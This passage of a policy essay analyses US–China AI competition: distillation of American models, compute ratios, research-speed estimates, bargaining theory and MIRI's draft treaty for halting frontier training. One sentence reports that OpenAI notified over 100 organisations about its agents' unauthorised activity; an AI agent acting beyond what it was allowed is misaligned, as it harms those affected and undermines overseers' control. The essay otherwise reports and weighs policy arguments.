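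Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations of distillation. By SCSP's count, Anthropic's disclosures cover at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic attributed to four Chinese companies. Alibaba accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges, MiniMax for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

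Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. It cited an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both governments have a stake in the question, because if distillation explains most of China's progress, Washington can defend its lead by guarding access to American models, and Beijing can claim less credit for that progress.

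Anthropic's counts do not show how much distillation helped Chinese developers catch up. DeepSeek came closest to the American frontier, in January 2025, and has by far the smallest count. Alibaba's exchanges took place between April and June 2026, long after most of the gap had closed. However, Anthropic can count only exchanges with Claude, and a Chinese developer could also have trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. SCSP concludes that benchmark data cannot separate China's own progress from what it gained by distillation.

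Experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect. DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to train smaller models that Alibaba had built. The largest of these had slightly fewer active parameters than R1 and scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97%. On a harder science test it scored 62%, against R1's 72%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Distillation therefore transfers some skills with very little compute but loses others, and a distilled model may look better on popular benchmarks than in general use. Distillation does not take much data either. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) were enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. From this and similar evidence, Epoch weakly guesses that distillation saves several times the compute but probably not ten times. That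 is consistent with the factor of nearly four that separates the formula from the measured lag, although other advantages could account for some of it.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distillation matters much less because developers now get their biggest improvements from reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever worked. The model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers are a poor substitute. Distilled examples mainly give the process a good start, and DeepSeek showed in its original R1 paper that a model can learn to reason without them. American companies get their starting examples by paying human experts through firms such as Scale and Mercor. China has plenty of experts too, but distilling is cheaper and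 less trouble than hiring them.

Epoch agrees that developers still need to do large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, so distillation can only partly explain why Chinese models stay close to American ones. It still matters because the head start it gives saves compute, which Chinese developers are short of.

### The fast-follow strategy

Some American observers think China plans to stay a little behind. In the "fast follow" strategy that Astral Codex Ten describes, China works to catch up in chip production, which it expects to take about ten years. In the meantime it accepts weaker models, but smuggles chips and takes American methods to keep the gap at one or two years when it might otherwise be four or five. It then tries to win by putting AI to use faster in factories, robots, drones and weapons. If that works, a somewhat worse model that runs a country's industry may be worth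 more than a better one that only answers questions.

The account rests mostly on private conversations, and Beijing has not announced such a strategy. It fits China's strength in manufacturing and its firms' reliance on foreign chips and models, but it fits the measured lag less well, since Chinese models already trail by less than one or two years. The plan also makes sense only if being ahead does not lead to a sudden leap. Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese leaders would not be so relaxed about a lag if they believed in recursive self-improvement, though it names DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as an exception. Epoch sees signs in China's latest five-year plan that Beijing is becoming more interested in the most advanced AI.

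### If China lost distillation and rented chips

American companies are now trying to block distillation, and the November rule has begun to cut off chips rented abroad. Whether Chinese models would stay close to American ones without distillation and rented chips depends on how much each contributes. The Zyphra researcher thinks losing distillation would barely affect Chinese developers, and Heim's argument suggests they could still find enough chips for a few very large runs.

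Anthropic takes the opposite view. It credits China with world-class talent but says Chinese developers have kept up by using loopholes in export controls and distilling American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting both chip exports and distillation. Qi has no such interest but also expects catching up to become harder, and Tang Jie, who leads Zhipu, has said the gap may already be widening.

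The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how far Chinese developers would fall behind without foreign compute and distillation. Chinese firms get about 30% of their compute from abroad, so losing it would make the compute gap about 1.4 times as large and add 1.7 months to the lag at 12-fold annual growth. If distillation triples what they get from each FLOP, losing that too would add another 5.3 months, and a seven-month lag would become 14. If distillation gives them only 1.5 times as much per FLOP, the lag would become about 11 months. Starting from the four-month lag that Epoch measured in 2026, the results are about 11 and eight months. Ahmed's figure of nine months falls between them.

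The setback could be larger because the two losses would make each other worse. Without distilled examples, developers would need more reinforcement learning, and Qi says training agents this way takes a great deal of compute because the model must attempt tasks repeatedly. The effect would take time to appear, since Chinese firms would keep their existing models and the chips they own. American models could also start improving faster than Chinese ones as they do more of the research that produces their successors. Qi considers this possibility more important than any single ranking, but says there is not yet enough evidence that it has happened.

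For a halt, the current lag may matter less than how it would change if the United States slowed down. *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's model quality into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If the American-derived part is large, slowing American models might slow Chinese ones too, without a treaty, a possibility raised in mtslive's *America First*. If the homegrown part is large, China would keep advancing and could catch up within months.

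## What extra compute is worth when models are nearly equal

If the United States slowed down and China caught up in model quality, American companies would still have far more chips. In a 2025 RAND commentary, the compute policy researcher Lennart Heim considered what that advantage would be worth, and he thought Washington was paying too much attention to model rankings.

### Heim's virtual employees

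Heim suggests thinking of AI systems as "virtual employees" that do the work of remote colleagues. He estimates that the United States has roughly ten times China's compute, so it could put about ten times as many to work in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research. He expects the advantage to compound as AI raises productivity and speeds up innovation. A country short of compute can also support fewer companies at the frontier and has less AI to sell abroad, which Heim considers a loss of influence.

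Heim had discussed a related point with Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers. Miller suggested that if chips mattered only for training, export controls could stop a rival from building a particular kind of AI. But chips that run a general model support many uses, he said, so restricting them mostly affects the rival's productivity. Heim replied that it depends, and recalled that frontier AI had barely come up when officials discussed the 2022 controls.

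Extra chips can only partly make up for weaker models. Letting a model reason for longer often produces better answers, but if a model can't find a certain flaw in a program, a thousand copies may all miss it. Heim's argument therefore works best when the two countries' models are nearly equal, as he expected them to be.

### Research speed grows as the square root of compute

In October 2026, Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, put a leading American developer's compute at about 3.5 times that of its Chinese counterpart. He estimated that, with equally good models, the American developer would do research about 1.9 times as fast. Heim did not work out how much faster a country with more chips would improve its models.

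Research speed grows less than proportionally with compute because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they know which to run next. If they run many at once, some repeat each other and others test ideas that an earlier result would have ruled out.

If research speed grows as a fixed power of compute, Parrack's two numbers are enough to find the power:

3.5^b = 1.9, so b = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

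Research speed therefore grows roughly as the square root of compute. A developer with four times the chips would work about twice as fast, and one that took three quarters of its chips off research would still work at about half speed.

The power probably rises as AI takes over more of the research. A common formula in economics treats research speed as proportional to L^a × C^b, where L is research labour and C is the compute for experiments. While people do the research, buying chips raises only C. Once AI does it, the same chips can also run more AI researchers, so L grows along with C and the power becomes a + b. The table shows how much faster the side with more compute would work at different powers. The middle row follows from Parrack's estimate, and the other two are illustrative.

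| Power of compute | 3.5 times the compute | 9 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (people do most of the research) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.51 (Parrack's estimate) | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 (AI does most of the research) | 2.7 | 5.8 |

Parrack's estimate does not fit the recent past well. If American developers had started level with Chinese ones at the beginning of 2023 and worked 1.9 times as fast, the lag would have grown by nearly six months a year, to about 17 months at the end of 2025. The measured lag averaged seven months over that period. The American speed advantage may have been smaller than 1.9 times, but Chinese developers also had access to American methods and model outputs, so they did not have to make all the progress themselves.

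Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing their parameters or copying research secrets. He cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that American developers are not on course to protect themselves against a state. One of his main reasons for wanting a slowdown is to give them time to do so.

Compute also helps the United States attract researchers. In Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang writes that many researchers from China move to American developers partly for the pay and partly because they get much more compute. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) described such advantages as a self-reinforcing cycle and thought that the gap in model capability should widen if technical trends held and export controls tightened. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for 2026 does not show the gap widening yet, although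 some of the other estimates do.

### What slowing down would cost an American developer

Because research speed grows slowly with compute, a developer can take many chips off research without losing much speed. An American developer with 3.5 times its Chinese rival's compute needs 29% of its chips to match the rival's total compute. If it used 57% for research, it would have twice as much research compute as the rival and work about 1.4 times as fast, leaving 43% for customers, safety and security. Parrack proposes something like this, with American research spending set at perhaps twice China's.

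A real developer also has to serve customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of how one might divide its chips, with 64% on research to make models more capable and 19% on serving customers. The rest goes mainly to safety systems and other research, or stands idle. They then cut capability research to 19% and raise the share for customers to 51%.

By the square-root rule, this developer's research would slow to a little over half its former speed, but it could run 2.7 times as many AI workers for customers. A Chinese rival with 1/3.5 of its compute that kept 64% of its chips on capability research would have almost exactly as much research compute as the American developer had left. The 3.5-fold edge would therefore be large enough for the American developer to make the whole shift without falling behind in research, provided the Chinese rival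 did not gain more from copying than the American one.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think that is probably too little to prevent a disaster without a more lasting policy. IFP would also move compute away from capability research, but only after automated AI research passed a danger threshold. Companies would then have incentives to shift chips and staff to wider use of AI or to safer research.

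### Nine times the workers, or seventeen

Unlike research speed, deployment grows in proportion to compute, so a country with nine times the chips can run nine times as many AI workers. Parrack imagines them working across the economy and, if necessary, for the military, with several AI defenders for every AI attacker China could field.

He regards a ratio of nine to one as something of a minimum, because China would have to take chips off deployment to keep up in research. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research, China has half a unit left for AI workers and the United States has 8.5. That is a ratio of 17 to 1, which is Parrack's figure.

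The figure assumes that American developers match China's research only once between them, but they compete and do not share their results. If three of them each match it, they use 1.5 units and leave 7.5, a ratio of 15 to 1. The ratio is 18 minus the number of American developers that match China, so with five it would still be 13 to 1. Most of the increase from a ratio of 9 to 1 comes from China's choice to halve its deployment. If China put only a fifth of its chips into research and the United States matched that once, the ratio would be 11 to 1.

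Parrack also says that each American developer could match China's research with a small fraction of its own compute, but this is harder to support. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's AI compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek about 1%. RAND put China's share at 12% in 2025, so half of it would be 6%. Matching that would take about 40% of Google's compute, at least 60% of OpenAI's and possibly more than OpenAI has. The estimates are rough, but the fraction is small only for the United States as a whole, or for a developer that wants to match DeepSeek alone.

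### If China pools its chips

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. Pooling would leave the national ratio at nine to one but could eliminate the lead of any single American developer. A single Chinese project with all of the country's 12% of world compute would have 80% as much compute as Google and more than OpenAI. By the square-root rule, Google would do research only about 1.1 times as fast as that project.

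Pooling every chip is unrealistic, because none would be left to run AI workers in the rest of the Chinese economy. Pooling half would give the project about as much compute as OpenAI and would leave the United States with a deployment advantage of something like Parrack's 15 or 17 to 1. The chips would also be awkward to combine, since they include both Huawei and Nvidia designs and, until the November rule takes full effect, a large share that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese researchers could run many small experiments on scattered chips, but the largest training runs need chips that are close together.

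In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China pools its share of compute and steals American research secrets and finished models, but never quite closes the gap. The project argues that it "all comes down to compute". The scenario reflects its authors' assumptions, so it does not settle whether pooling would work. But pooling weakens Parrack's case about research much more than his case about deployment, because Chinese planners can move chips from running AI workers to AI research but can't use the same chips for both at once.

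### If export controls fail, or the lead slips

A country that slows its research and relies on its chip lead needs that lead to last. Parrack raises the possibility that the United States slows down and export controls then fail. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that, on paper, Chinese chips were about ten times slower than Western ones in 2018, but Huawei's later Ascend 910C was only three times slower than Nvidia's B200. Huawei's 2026 flagship is further behind, and Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

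In Rhodium's least favourable forecast for the United States, the compute ratio falls to three to one by 2030. The United States would lose much more of its advantage in deployment than in research. Its advantage in AI workers would fall from nine times to three times, while its research advantage, if it pooled all its chips, would fall only from 3.1 times to about 1.8. If China put half its compute into research and three American developers each matched it, they would use half of all American compute. The United States would then have three times as much compute as China left for deployment, compared with 15 times if the overall ratio were still nine to one.

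Parrack's remaining worry is that the United States loses its lead by accident and China pulls ahead. By his figures, the United States could probably recover, since a developer that fell six months behind and then worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival would draw level in a little under seven months. But the 1.9 figure applies only if the two sides' models are equally good. If AI does much of the research, the side with the better model gets more out of each chip, so the American developer would catch up more slowly. If research were accelerating sharply, it might not catch up at all. Washington could reduce the risk by keeping American research at twice China's level, but it would have to know China's level, and outsiders disagree even about how many chips Huawei makes.

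AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argued in August 2026 that the lead is safer if an American slowdown also slows China. Besides distillation and espionage, tilmanr and Schaeffer list less obvious ways Chinese developers benefit from American work, such as buying practice tasks for reinforcement learning from American suppliers and using American models in their own research. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it may help Chinese developers a great deal and is relatively easy to stop.

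Another reason Parrack thinks the lead is safe is that a steadier pace may not be slower. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a release it had to cancel. It has also told more than 100 organisations about its agents' unauthorised activity. If more careful work would have avoided those setbacks, a developer that works more carefully loses less speed than it appears to. The evidence comes mostly from one company, though, and Chinese developers may be able to learn from its mistakes without making them.

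### Whose customers, and whose models

American cloud companies rent many of their chips to customers abroad. A French company that rents Nvidia chips from Amazon adds to France's AI workforce, even though analysts may count the chips as American. The US government could not easily move these chips to research or defence, because the cloud companies have contracts to honour and need the revenue to pay for their next data centres. The nine-to-one ratio is therefore a better measure of what the country could do in an emergency than of what it does now.

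Wang points out that American developers can also earn much more from customers than Chinese developers can, and the revenue pays for talent. The gap in AI infrastructure spending is even larger. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion over three years.

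Some of that American infrastructure runs Chinese models. Bresnick (2026) writes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. American firms such as Together AI and Fireworks also run Chinese models, and Nvidia publishes resources that help companies do so on its chips. China cannot make enough chips to serve users abroad, but it does not have to, because anyone can download its models and run them on American hardware.

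If Chinese models can spread on American chips, a country's reach abroad depends less on its own chips than Heim suggested. Bresnick and his co-authors expect wider use to bring China influence and its developers some revenue. But wider use does not give China more AI workers of its own, because the cloud companies and their customers decide what the copies of the models do, and Washington could restrict the service.

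Open models also affect how many AI workers each country can run. If a Chinese model did the same job with half the computation, China could run twice as many copies, and the American advantage would shrink from nine to one to 4.5 to one. But an American company could download the same model and restore the ratio. Efficiency would help China more than the United States only if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models.

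### Where more AI workers help most

Nine times the AI workers produce nine times as much only when nothing else limits the work. Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a partial speed-up is worth. If AI can do a share f of a job and does that share s times as fast as people would, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose China has enough AI workers to do their share of the job ten times as fast as people would, and the United States has nine times as many and does that share 90 times as fast. The table shows how much faster each country finishes the whole job than people working alone.

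| Share of the job AI can do | China | United States | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.5 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 90 | 9 |

If laboratory work and patient trials take up half the time needed to develop a drug, the American advantage is worth about 9%. It may be worth even less in building a factory. Many jobs depend on data that a company doesn't have, or on staff who must check the results and change how they work. The formula also overstates the American advantage, because it assumes that 90 times as many workers can divide up a task perfectly.

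China's emphasis on efficient models and on getting companies to use AI suits this kind of work. Brookings judges that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) mattered. Another Brookings article, *China is running multiple AI races*, attributes China's different emphasis partly to the limits on Chinese developers and partly to Beijing's priorities. Because China has a large manufacturing base, it might get more out of fewer AI workers in industry, at least while the supply of machines and people limits production.

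Extra compute matters most in automated AI research, where nearly all of the work happens on computers and chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments. Research speed would still grow more slowly than compute, because long training runs take time however many researchers there are. But the advantage could be much larger than 1.9, and it could compound as better models became better researchers.

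Other sciences may fall somewhere in between. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, the world could make a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even if compute stops growing and AI does not improve itself. If they are right, a country could gain a great deal from its existing chips during a halt, provided its models were already good enough to do research when it began.

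## What each state would give up in a halt

A halt would leave both countries their chips, so each would keep much of the value of its compute. How much each would lose depends on its no-deal baseline, the future it expects without a treaty. Washington and Beijing may expect very different futures.

Suppose the best American models are six months ahead of the best Chinese models when both countries halt development. If the United States expected its lead to grow to 18 months by 2028, it gives up a year of additional lead by halting. If it expected Chinese developers to catch up, halting preserves a six-month lead that it would otherwise have lost. China avoids falling another year behind in the first case and gives up the chance to catch up in the second.

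Both countries would also forgo the benefits of better models, from new medicines to company profits, but would avoid some danger and expense. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two AI powers stop raising capability but continue safety research. Under the paper's assumptions, both are better off because the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development fall while their relative positions stay the same. In practice those positions are changing, so each country has to consider who will be stronger a few years after signing.

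### Why shifting power spoils bargains

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight wars. Fighting destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so there is always some settlement that both would prefer. One of his answers is that nobody can enforce the settlement. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be content with its share, but later it will have good reason to ask for more. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can arise even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly. In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger.

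Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose that state B has a 60% chance of winning a war this year and, because state A is growing, a 45% chance next year. War destroys a tenth of whatever they are fighting over. If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the prize. If it waits, A will have a 55% chance of winning and will settle for nothing below 0.55 × 0.9 = 49.5%, so B can hope for 50.5% at most. B does better to fight, although both sides would gain if A could bind itself to leave B 56%. When the two sides care enough about the future, peace fails if

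Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. With d at 10%, a shift of a little over 11 percentage points is enough.

Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders ran serious risks of war partly because they feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have gained by promising not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise, and Fearon thinks it was not worth proposing.

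Powell's reasoning covers any inefficient way of securing a share before power shifts, including coups and civil wars. A state that expects to lose ground in AI might race to the frontier, cut off its rival's chips or, at the extreme, use force. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems.

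In bargaining over a halt, the commitment problem mostly affects when each side wants a deal. A side that expects to grow stronger does better to wait for better terms, while a side that expects to weaken wants a deal now, if it can find one that will last. The two countries may switch positions within a few years. The American compute lead will probably grow in 2027 and could grow or shrink after that, so Washington may be able to wait now but want a deal quickly by 2030.

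A halt can also shift power even if both countries comply. In Gan's main example, each country's compute doubles every six months during the pause. The country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier at the start, but only 5.7 months after two years. Under Gan's assumed costs and payoffs, the agreement is no longer worth the monitoring it requires once that time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, there would be no agreement at all. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the exact months mean little. But as long as the number of chips keeps growing, a secret programme gets faster every month, and MIRI wants a halt that could last decades.

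Fearon points out that a rising state may have reason to limit the sources of its growing strength, so that its rival has less cause to act against it. An agreement to stop adding chips would set a similar limit.

### The case that a halt throws away a win

A halt looks very expensive to Washington if four claims are true.

1. Compute decides who has the best models. Feith testified that "the decisive factor is likely to be compute", and Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient for frontier models.
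2. Compute will count for more as AI does more of the research. In 2025 AI Futures Project modelled a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI researcher as good as the best human ones. Progress sped up only 25 times, because there were not enough chips to test all their ideas. By the estimates in the last section, a developer with 3.5 times its rival's compute would go from working 1.9 times as fast to 2.7 times as fast. Its lead would then grow by 7.6 months a year instead of 5.7, and each of those months would contain more progress than a month does now.
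3. The American lead in chips will last until then. AI Futures Project expected the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028. It thought China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stayed mediocre, and in the late 2030s if enforcement became robust.
4. Getting there first brings a lasting advantage. Rhodium Group treats this as the fundamental question in the whole dispute over technology controls: does full recursive self-improvement give the front-runner a decisive lead, or do its effects arrive gradually?

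If all four hold, the United States would win the race within a few years without a deal. By signing a halt in 2027, it would give up that win shortly before achieving it, and China would avoid a loss.

Rhodium attributes the core of this view to Anthropic and many "tech hawks", who think the United States has a limited window in which to use its compute lead. They use this view mainly to argue for tighter chip controls. Anthropic wants to pace frontier AI development but, as Rhodium describes the argument, thinks the US can do so only if controls slow China at the same time. AI Futures Project wrote that it would be happiest if the two countries stopped racing. So several of the people behind these premises do not want an unrestrained race. For the premises to justify refusing a halt, a government must also believe that it could control whatever it built.

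The claim of a lasting advantage has the least support so far. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with a fraction of the compute, partly by copying. A lead that erodes so quickly brings little benefit unless something changes, for instance if American models start to improve so fast that methods from a few months earlier are no longer worth copying. Jensen Huang, whom Rhodium places on the other side of the debate, plays down self-improvement as another step in AI's normal development.

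The timing of any intelligence explosion is also uncertain. AI Futures Project conceded that if it came only in the 2030s, China would be in a strong position. An American official who expected it that late would see the United States as the declining side in Fearon's bargain, and so ought to want a lasting halt soon.

### The case that the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack draws the opposite conclusion from the same compute lead. He thinks the real American advantage is a lead of several years in compute, which slower research would leave intact, rather than a few months' lead in research that China could mostly copy or steal. Amodei similarly says coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead.

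This argument also depends on three premises that could fail. The first is that the research lead is small and hard to protect, which the measured lag and the record of distillation support. The second is that the compute lead will last through the slowdown. That lead is certain when the slowdown begins but much less certain in 2030. The third is that China will not overtake the United States while American developers are holding back.

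In Gan's model, the follower advances each month by its own research plus about 11% of the gap between it and the leader, which represents everything it learns from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower slows down as the gap narrows because it has less left to learn. A follower that starts six months behind needs a year to draw level, and 81% of its initial speed comes from the leader's work. Gan took the assumption that catching up takes a year from a worked example by AI Futures Project and calculated the 81% from it. Scher and colleagues estimated only about six months for the nearest Chinese company.

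Gan also calculated that a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. A compute lead therefore gives the leader time, as Parrack argues, but that time runs out if only one side stops. In Gan's calibration, some domestic rules that lower the leader's own risk of catastrophe even raise the world's risk, because they slow the leader late in the process and let a racing rival catch up when models are already very capable.

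A halt would require more than the pacing Parrack and Amodei discuss, because a developer that paces itself can speed up if a rival gets close. Under a halt, the United States would keep its advantage in AI workers and could hold the rest of its compute in reserve. If the agreement broke down, American developers could restart with many more chips than Chinese developers. This reserve would be very valuable at the start of a halt, but its value ten years later would depend on how many chips China had built by then.

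The American arguments for racing and for slowing down both depend on the compute lead lasting, either until AI research takes off or until the slowdown ends. They disagree about how much a month at the frontier matters. If self-improvement gives the first country to reach it a permanent advantage, the months used up by a halt are the most valuable the United States will ever have. If its effects arrive gradually, those months matter about as much as any others, and the country can reasonably use them for safety.

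### China's good models and scarce chips

The claim that the US lead in compute is about to decide the AI contest suggests that the US would give up a lot in a halt, but it should also make a halt attractive to China. If the claim is true, Chinese models may never again be as close to American ones as they are now, and China gains most by stopping before the gap widens.

Training runs are also outgrowing China's supply of chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites estimates that a leading model could need millions by 2030. Chinese firms have the equivalent of about 3.3 million H100s, by the rough estimate given earlier, so they could easily find 25,000 chips, but training one model on two million would take most of the chips that others are using. A halt now would end the contest while China still has enough chips to compete.

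The halt would have to bind American developers in practice and cover their work on unreleased models. China would also have to accept staying a few months behind the United States for as long as the agreement lasted.

Being nearly level also tempts both sides to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. It finds that a race is most likely when the states are near parity.

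A simplified version of the game shows why. Let a safe win be worth 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. If two equally matched states both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, it has an 85% chance of winning safely and a 15% chance of catastrophe, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing is therefore the better choice when C is below about 2.3, meaning the state considers a catastrophe less than 2.3 times as bad as a win is good. Above that, a joint pause can hold, but only if each state trusts the other to keep to it. If a loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the joint pause is worth 0.65 and the threshold falls to about 1.3, so a state that fears defeat less will accept a pause more readily.

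Roussel and colleagues combine computing power, research progress and GDP into a single measure of the gap between the two states. Their game is therefore hard to apply to the United States and China, which are close in model quality but far apart in compute. Their small gap in model quality puts them in the region where both sides race, but their compute gap may put them in a more lopsided situation that the paper also describes. In that situation, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind it races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

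China's reasons to refuse a halt come from the same shortage of chips. If existing models can keep running, China would have fewer AI workers than the US for as long as the halt lasts. It could tolerate that if the alternative were worse, but much less easily if the shortage were about to end. A planner in Beijing who expects large-scale domestic chip production by the early 2030s could see a halt as an American attempt to lock in a lead just before it fades, and could cite AI Futures Project's forecast in support.

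In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, 2026), Goldstein and Salib assume that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat would make having no deal worse for China without changing the deal itself. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls mentioning at a meeting in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had spent more than a decade building towards nuclear coordination. A counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark doesn't establish Chinese policy, but the weaker party to any such agreement has reason to be wary.

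### A gamble on 2030

China's choice depends largely on how it rates its own chip industry. If the two countries' models are equally good, the number of AI workers each can run depends only on its compute. If the United States has R times as much compute as China, China has 1/(R + 1) of the two countries' total, or 10% at a ratio of 9 to 1.

Suppose also that the two governments are considering a stock freeze, which would stop each country's total number of AI chips from growing. Without it, the US–China ratio in 2030 will be one of the two that Rhodium forecasts under strict American enforcement. It will be 17 to 1 if Chinese chip production stays weak, giving China a 5.6% share, or 5 to 1 if production does well, giving China 16.7%.

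If China gives the better outcome a probability p, its expected share without a deal, in per cent, is

16.7p + 5.6(1 − p)

A freeze at 9 to 1 gives it 10%, which exceeds this only when p is below (10 − 5.6) / (16.7 − 5.6), or about 40%. The same calculation for other starting ratios gives the following results.

| Ratio at the freeze | China's share | China gains if it gives 5 to 1 a chance below |
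|---|---|---|
| 6 to 1 | 14.3% | 79% |
| 9 to 1 | 10.0% | 40% |
| 12 to 1 | 7.7% | 19% |

These starting ratios span the published estimates of the gap in 2026, so uncertainty about the present matters as much as uncertainty about the future. A Chinese government that gave its chip industry even odds of success would gain from a freeze if the true ratio today were six to one, but lose if it were twelve to one.

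If ratios of 17 to 1 and 5 to 1 are equally likely, China's average share is 11.1%, the same as it would have at 8 to 1. A freeze at 9 to 1 would give it 10%, leaving it slightly worse off. Averaging the ratios instead of the shares gives 11 to 1, which makes the freeze look better for China than it is.

The calculation also assumes that Washington enforces its controls strictly. Under Rhodium's looser policy, the ratio in 2030 is 5 to 1 or 3 to 1, and either is better for China than any freeze in the table. If Beijing puts the chance of strong domestic production at 30% whatever Washington does, it would gain from a freeze at 9 to 1 only if it were at least 89% sure of strict enforcement. If Beijing shares Rhodium's expectation that Washington will follow a course between the two policies, it should wait.

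The two countries' shares always add up to 100%, so the United States loses whatever share China gains from a freeze. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the United States gains from a freeze only if it thinks China's chance of strong production is above 40%. Both governments can therefore expect to gain only if each rates its own prospects lower than the other does.

If Washington put the chance of strong Chinese production at 20% and Beijing put it at 60%, no ratio would satisfy both. The United States would accept none below about 12 to 1, and China would accept none above about 7 to 1.

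Fearon describes a disagreement of this kind before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side even odds, so the two estimates added up to far more than 100%. Japan knew more about its army than Russia did, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts. Similarly, Beijing knows better than Washington how many good Huawei chips its factories produce, but any claim that production is going well would sound like bargaining.

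Timing makes agreement harder still, because the United States would most want to freeze the ratio at its peak, when China would gain most by holding out. Rhodium expects the ratio to reach 12 to 1 in 2027 under strict enforcement. A freeze then would suit the United States if it thought China's chip industry had more than a 19% chance of doing well, and would suit China only if it thought the chance was lower.

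The example leaves out some important considerations. Both states might value a halt in itself because they fear losing control of AI. If each thought that benefit was worth three percentage points of share, a freeze at 9 to 1 would suit both, even with the opposing forecasts above. If the winner takes everything, China may get nothing with either 10% or 5.6% of the compute, so it would lose little by gambling on the better outcome. Cheating could make a frozen share worthless, which is why *The Closing Window* (2026) says any international restraint would probably require states to believe that violations will be detected and punished.

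## A freeze set by compute thresholds

Chips and training runs are easier to check than most things in AI, and MIRI's draft treaty, the fullest proposal for a halt, is based on them. Scher and colleagues offer the treaty's numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

### Limits on training

Under the draft, anyone may train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP, about a week on 16 H100s, without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. They also check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A 10^24 FLOP run would cost about a million dollars,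 according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

The draft would let people keep using all existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published many of them, which no government could then recall. The draft counts any further training of an older model as post-training and bans it above 10^23 FLOP, to prevent large improvements. Each country would therefore keep the best models it had when it signed.

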